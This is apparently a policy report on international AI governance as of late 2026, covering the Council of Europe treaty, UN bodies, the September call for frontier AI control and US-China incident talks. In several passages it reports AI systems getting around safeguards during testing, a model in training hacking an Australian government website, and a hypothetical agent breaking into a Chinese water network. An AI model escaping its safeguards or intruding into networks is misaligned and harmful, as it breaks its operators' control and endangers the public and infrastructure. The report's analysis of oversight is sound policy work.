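The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. It began work on an AI treaty in 2019, and its members drafted the text with help from the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several others. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

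The Council of Europe (2024) convention requires each party to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People must be able to complain when an AI system seriously affects their rights, and governments should try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Governments must also have rules for assessing and reducing risks, including testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". Each government decides when testing is appropriate, and the convention does not set a common test or a level of danger at which a release must stop.

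These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. So far, Norway has declared that it will apply the duties to companies directly, the EU that it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine that it will take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. An American administration that relies on voluntary agreements could try to present them as appropriate measures too.

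Little of the convention is specific to frontier AI. It has no extra rules for the most capable models, and its definition of an AI system also covers a program that calculates welfare payments. A government could argue that a model that helps people make biological weapons threatens the right to life and restrict it on that basis, but it could do the same under its own law without the convention.

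The convention's exemptions also exclude much of what worries safety researchers from its scope. National defence is outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. SecurityWeek objects that in tense times a government can call almost anything a matter of national security. It quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who doubts that such heavily qualified duties can be enforced.

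The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Australia cannot use the convention against the United States over the OpenAI model that hacked an Australian health statistics website, because Australia has not signed it and the United States has not ratified it. Even if both countries were parties, the model was still in training, so Australia would first have to show that the exemption did not apply, perhaps because the intrusion threatened people's privacy. The convention would then entitle Australia only to negotiate with the United States or raise the dispute with the other parties.

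A Conference of the Parties will meet to discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Council of Europe's staff will support the conference, and non-member parties will contribute to the cost. According to the Council of Europe's summary, the conference will determine how far parties are carrying out the convention. However, the treaty gives it no inspectors, no right to demand documents from a company and no penalty for a party that breaks the rules. Supervision is left to independent domestic bodies that each party sets up or chooses. Hoffman and colleagues found that, outside trade and finance, only treaties with enforcement were associated with better results, so this design does not look promising.

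The convention was also not yet in force on 23 October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By that date, 20 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the other four ratifications have to come from the 15 members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Once the convention has the ratifications it needs, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the remaining four came in December 2026, it would enter into force in April 2027, and the first reports would be due in 2029.

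The treaty has been slow despite its weak duties. The drafters needed about five years to reach a text, and more than two years later it still lacked four ratifications. Leaving is faster, since any party can withdraw at any time, with effect after a similar wait of three to four months.

The convention could still be the basis for something stricter. Its preamble allows governments to add further agreements on particular issues, an approach governments also used to protect the ozone layer. Parties that wanted rules for frontier models could write a separate protocol without the others. Amending the convention itself would be harder, because every party has to accept the change. China did not take part in the drafting, so it could join only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

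### The UN's panel and Dialogue

China has a seat in the UN General Assembly, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through a resolution adopted without a vote. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and under the resolution the Secretary-General is to support them from existing resources.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Secretary-General chose the candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel shows that a UN body can start work over American objections, at least if it makes no demands on American companies.

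The Panel's task is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Each year it must write a policy-relevant report that does not tell governments what to do, and present it to the Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Between reports, the Panel publishes shorter briefs, the first in September 2026. A second, released the day before a UN summit in Barbados that November, recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Network's joint tests support this advice, because AI judges were less reliable in some languages than in others.

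The Panel has no laboratory and no right to see an unreleased model. Elbalad's *إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدمة* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has invited people from frontier developers and safety institutes to contribute to the Panel's work. Developers can decline, and if they do, the Panel will learn about a dangerous ability only after someone else has published evidence of it.

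The Global Dialogue is a meeting open to every UN member, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, and the UN's envoy for digital technologies run its secretariat, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of each session write a non-binding summary.

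Guterres asked for worldwide controls on AI at the opening in Geneva (Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined an international discussion on AI before. The Dialogue therefore reaches many governments that belong to neither the Network nor Pax Silica.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue could do much about a model that is a week from release and can break into an electricity grid. An evaluator could tell a Panel member, if the company's access agreement allowed it, but that member would have no power to summon the developer or test the model. The Panel could describe the danger in a brief for governments to discuss at the next Dialogue, which might be ten months away.

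The General Assembly could create a stronger body by majority vote, but it could not give that body the right to enter a data centre in Texas, because its resolutions only recommend action to governments. The Security Council can bind governments, but the United States and China each have a veto there. A UN inspectorate for AI would therefore need a separate treaty or the consent of every state it inspected.

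In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. China stressed cooperation and access for developing countries, and left membership, voting and funding to later talks. If China paid most of the costs and supplied the models, the organisation could work much like a lead-state arrangement even with a treaty. The voting rules and the terms for leaving would matter more to China's partners than the organisation's name, as they did in Intelsat.

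### The call of 21 September

Two smaller European states made the most prominent request for a stronger institution. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

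The leaders refer to AI systems that have recently got around safeguards during testing and broken into real computer networks. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* sets out three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures and mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to people who can evaluate models.
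- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

The call is not binding and creates none of this. Its first request is addressed to companies, but a company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors, so governments would have to pass laws. The third request leaves the most important choices open. An institution could "enable" verification by sending inspectors to data centres, or only by publishing methods for others to use. The leaders also do not say what the capability levels should be or who would decide that a model had passed one. If a company had to report this about its own model, it would in effect decide when governments met. Once they met, the institution could not halt anything unless a later agreement gave it that power.

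Stubb and Støre left these questions open partly to attract more signatures. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb told Politico he would personally prefer a UN body like the IAEA, but did not want to lose governments wary of the UN. He hopes the United States and China will eventually join. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. Støre wants the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, to take up the subject because he sees them as more focused than the UN.

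The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it avoids the main weakness of the Norwegian and Finnish list. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff to test models or check whether members keep their promises. Britain will also have to decide how hard to press the United States, since its AI institute relies on American goodwill.

By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed the call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Support had grown quickly from 20 countries two months earlier, but this shows little about how many governments would accept real duties. Most of the known signatories have no frontier developer to restrain, so they gave up almost nothing by signing.

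France promoted a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He wants companies to agree to its principles before they can sell in a market. This is a more concrete threat than anything in the Norwegian and Finnish call, but no group of governments has adopted his proposal.

Some campaigners think that all such calls waste time. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to use existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions. The slow progress of the Framework Convention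 supports his point about time. But his remedy depends on the American government, which prefers voluntary promises, and it would not help countries that cannot prosecute an American company effectively.

### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres made his own request on 23 November, asking states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He was speaking at an AI safety summit that the UN held with Barbados in Bridgetown. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot carry this out alone.

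The framework would also have "independent and credible oversight", which sounds like an inspectorate. But three days earlier his envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build up their own safety institutions. On that description, it would be closer to a consortium. The overseers might then comment on how well a country tests models, but they could not overrule that country.

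Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. The summit did not try to negotiate an agreement. It called for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants suggested that regions share pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

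The need for such help is large. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A poor country could receive a precise warning about a flaw in its hospital software and have nobody to fix it. Funding response teams would reduce this danger even if the leading AI powers agreed to nothing else.

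Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted governments to have more control over the models their countries buy. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of the sale. Such a switch could help if a model running part of a Barbadian bank malfunctioned. It would not stop an AI agent in another country from attacking the same bank, because the agent would not be using Barbados's access. To stop the attack, Barbados would need the company to shut the agent down, or a government that could order the company to. Mottley also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, but no international body has the authority to award that compensation.

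The table separates what states have set up from what they have only proposed.

| Body or proposal | Status | Who decides | Power to inspect or forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Signed by 20 states and the EU; only the EU had ratified by 23 October 2026 | Each party under its own law; the parties jointly make recommendations | None at international level |
| UN scientific panel | Members appointed in February 2026 | Its 40 members, who report to the Global Dialogue | None |
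| Global Dialogue | First session in July 2026 | Nobody; the co-chairs summarise the discussion | None |
| Institution in the call of 21 September | Proposal backed by 32 states and the European Commission | Not specified | Would enable verification; no power to forbid |
| Guterres's framework | Proposal, with a target of late 2027 | Not specified | Oversight, without stated powers |

### Everyone affected or a willing few

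Supporters of the UN argue that everyone exposed to a risk should have a say in managing it. Mottley said that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them, and Guterres insists that only the UN has the legitimacy to lead, because the whole world is represented there. Buchanan and Keohane's standard supports their case only in part, because it also depends on whether a body achieves more than the feasible alternatives.

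The UN has been slow to set up even bodies that place no limits on states or companies. Governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI in September 2024, took 11 months to agree on the terms, and held the first Dialogue 11 months after that. A treaty with inspections would be much harder to negotiate, and the US government has already rejected the idea. During a visit to China in November, President Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation of AI, according to Arab48's *الأمم المتحدة تدعو إلى رقابة دولية مستقلة على مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). He also said he and President Xi wanted safeguards, but a deal between the two of them would leave out almost everyone at the Bridgetown summit.

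A coalition of middle powers, meaning states with some wealth and influence but few or no frontier developers, would not have to wait for either of them. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission all backed the September call, and they or their institutes already test models together in the Network. They could start sharing reports of serious incidents within months. They could also agree to warn each other about dangerous models, which would help when a finding fails to pass from one institute to another.

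Most of the companies that the coalition's members want to influence are American or Chinese, and access to the members' markets is probably their best means of pressure. Suppose that an American developer earns 30% of its income in those markets, and that a thorough outside test would delay each new model and cost the company 5% of its total income. If the coalition bars untested models, the company loses less by accepting the test than by leaving. Leaving would be the smaller loss if the company earned only 3% of its income there.

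The company could also release the model on time everywhere else and submit it for testing only before selling it in the coalition. The delay would then affect 30% of its sales and cost it 1.5% of its income instead of 5%. The coalition would get its test, but criminals elsewhere may already have the model. To prevent this, its members would have to exclude any model that was on sale anywhere before they had tested it. This rule would go further than the EU's AI Act, and the members would have to stick to it when their own companies complained that foreign competitors had better AI.

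Washington could retaliate by cutting off the coalition's users, as it cut off all foreign users of two models in June. The coalition would have some leverage through Dutch chip-making machines, since the Netherlands signed the September call. But the Netherlands was also expected to join Pax Silica, and using those machines to pressure the United States would mean opposing the leader of a coalition it wanted to join.

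The number of members a body needs depends on its task. Middle powers can share incident reports, train evaluators and test released models in their own languages without the United States or China. They can't inspect a data centre or stop a training run in those countries, and even a UN body with nearly two hundred members would need the two governments' consent to do so.

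## The United States-China dialogue in practice

The United States and China began regular talks about AI in 2026. These talks fit none of the three forms. Neither government can set terms for the other, as a lead state does for its partners. The two do not pool testing, and nothing they have published creates an organisation or a binding duty. The talks still matter to all three. A deal with Beijing could change what Washington asks of its allies. The Network of AI institutes has no Chinese member to contact about a dangerous Chinese model, and a treaty body could do little without both governments' consent.

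### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their accounts of the meeting, but neither offered a way to verify compliance.

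President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to new channels for consultation, though DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls their promise uncertain. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng for about eight hours in New York. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), they discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents.

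Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. He told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The remark was probably a complaint about chip controls as well as an offer to cooperate. After the visit, each government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese wrote "AI".

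The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to use the American term. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The choice of term could matter if the governments ever agree in writing to report "SI incidents". A government that wanted to avoid reporting a break-in by an ordinary AI agent could argue that the agent was not superintelligent.

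### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to use the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested that the two sides might also agree on how to respond to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to terrorists and other non-state groups. If American and Chinese experts compared tests, they would be doing some of the Network's work without its members.

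Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not explain what the guardrails would require or when the two sides would negotiate them. During the same trip he had rejected any global regulation of AI.

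Bessent told CNBC, also on 20 November, that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this rule from the interview: humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles on its own would break the first version but not necessarily the second. Under either version, an officer who approved a list of a thousand targets in a minute might count as the human involved.

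| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange, as announced in September | "By" November | "In" November |
| Rules for AI, after Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Humans take part in major decisions | AI stays under human control; nothing specific to the military |

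The Chinese entries for Shenzhen come from the state news agency Xinhua, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and from volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The latter found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published the following week, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, so the evidence for it is Bessent's account. The 2024 nuclear commitment covered far fewer decisions, but it is better evidence of what China accepts because Beijing published it too.

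No text of the guardrails had appeared by the end of November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research group, as saying before the meeting that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump could allow the talks because he believed the United States was ahead.

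### Chip controls in the same week

Washington was trying to protect that lead while it prepared for the meeting. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, a few days after its release. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury helped draft the new controls. Bessent was therefore negotiating about shared risks while his own department worked to restrict China's computing power.

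Chip controls could make a later agreement easier to enforce, because in Gan's model of a pause, a follower with fewer chips is easier to deter from cheating. But Beijing has less reason to accept limits if it expects Washington to tighten the controls regardless. Chinese officials may also suspect that questions about their models' abilities are meant to help Washington decide which chips to withhold next.

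### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Some commentators compare the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a pair of teleprinter links. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up the link, which opened that August.

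| | Moscow–Washington hotline | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Signed memorandum with a technical annex | A sentence in each government's list of September results |
| Who is at each end | Operators, who pass messages to the head of government | Unpublished |
| When to use it | "In time of emergency", with no definition | For "incidents", with no definition |
| What a government must report | Nothing | Unpublished |
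| How fast | No deadline, but the link runs continuously and delivery must be prompt | Unpublished |

Bessent has only partly answered the last two questions. He said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He did not say whether warnings would be mandatory, how serious an incident must be, or whether "prompt" means an hour or a week.

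The Tribune's article argues that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that nobody will know when to use a hotline without a defined threshold. The hotline's record only partly supports this. It was first used in a crisis in 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours that involved no nuclear incident. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. He didn't need a defined threshold to know when to use it, because he could see that the Soviet Union might mistake the flight for an attack.

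Washington and Beijing could open their channel now and agree on definitions later, since definitions become more important once a government has a duty to report. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise had a working hotline for eight years before they agreed, in 1971, to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

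The United States and China do not yet have a habit of answering each other's calls in military crises. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China refused. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. An AI channel will help only if the officials who receive messages are allowed to reply.

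### An AI agent in a Chinese water network

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent that slips past its safeguards and enters the network of a water company in Chongqing. Engineers there see an intruder with an American internet address copying the pump settings. They can't tell whether it is an AI agent or an American spy, since both might exploit the same flaw. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' preview, doubts that either government could now assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

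If the American company reads its logs on Monday, Beijing has already had more than a day to consider its response. The company then has to tell its own government, and in October American officials were still considering whether to make such reports compulsory. An official in Washington has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing, then find out whom to contact there. The published texts do not name a contact office in either country. If Beijing sends a message first, the Americans have to find out which company ran the agent before they can answer.

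Beijing would also need a reason to believe the answer. The Americans could announce when the company will shut the agent down, and the engineers in Chongqing could check whether the intruder disappears then, but a spy could also leave at the announced time. The company's logs would be better evidence because they show what instructions the agent received, though the company may refuse to share them if they reveal how it trains its models. To avoid arguing about this during an emergency, the two governments could agree beforehand on a short report covering the addresses the agent used, when it started and stopped, which systems it entered and which flaw it exploited.

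Washington might prefer to say nothing if it thinks China has not noticed the incident. Suppose admitting it would do Washington 1 unit of harm through embarrassment, and Chinese retaliation would do 50. If China finds the agent without a warning, there is a 10% chance that it retaliates, so the expected harm from discovery is 5. A warning removes this risk. Washington is therefore better off staying silent if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 20%. A voluntary channel would then carry news of conspicuous incidents but miss those that are hard to notice, which may do more damage because nobody is working to repair the harm.

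The case is different if the agent runs on a Chinese model. Several Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, so a criminal in Ohio could use one to attack an American hospital. The Chinese government would not know about the attack, and it is unclear whether Bessent would count it as an incident involving China's models. For downloadable models, the channel would be more useful for requesting help than for giving warnings.

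### Two powers and everyone else

One view is that a treaty with real force has to begin with an agreement between the two leading AI powers. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this view. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other states negotiated changes before the treaty opened for signature the next year. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, China's foreign ministry spokesman similarly described the AI talks as a route to global governance in which the UN should play a central role. The United States has not endorsed that role for the UN.

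The Tribune's article takes the opposite view, that the dialogue could let two powers make rules for everyone else. Neither power signed the September call by other states' leaders for control of frontier AI. Trump's phrase "the two of us" adds to the worry, as does his remark that "whoever wins SI wins", reported in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty also supports this view, because it let the two powers that drafted it, along with Britain, France and China, keep their nuclear weapons while barring every other member from having them.

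The worry is premature, since the two governments have not published any rules that they could impose on others. According to the Tribune's article, their competition for customers will probably limit how closely they cooperate, which would give countries such as India some leverage. The article urges India to use this leverage to influence how an "incident" is defined before Washington and Beijing settle the definition alone.

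That definition is the best place for other states to start. If an incident means only harm by one power to the other, neither would have to warn anyone about an agent like the OpenAI one that hacked an Australian government website. The channel could still prevent a war between the two powers, which would benefit everyone, but Australia would gain more from a rule that whichever government sends an alert must also inform any other country whose networks the agent has entered. Trump said he expected to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Australia, Canada and Germany, which belong to the G20 and backed the September call, could propose such a rule to both leaders there.
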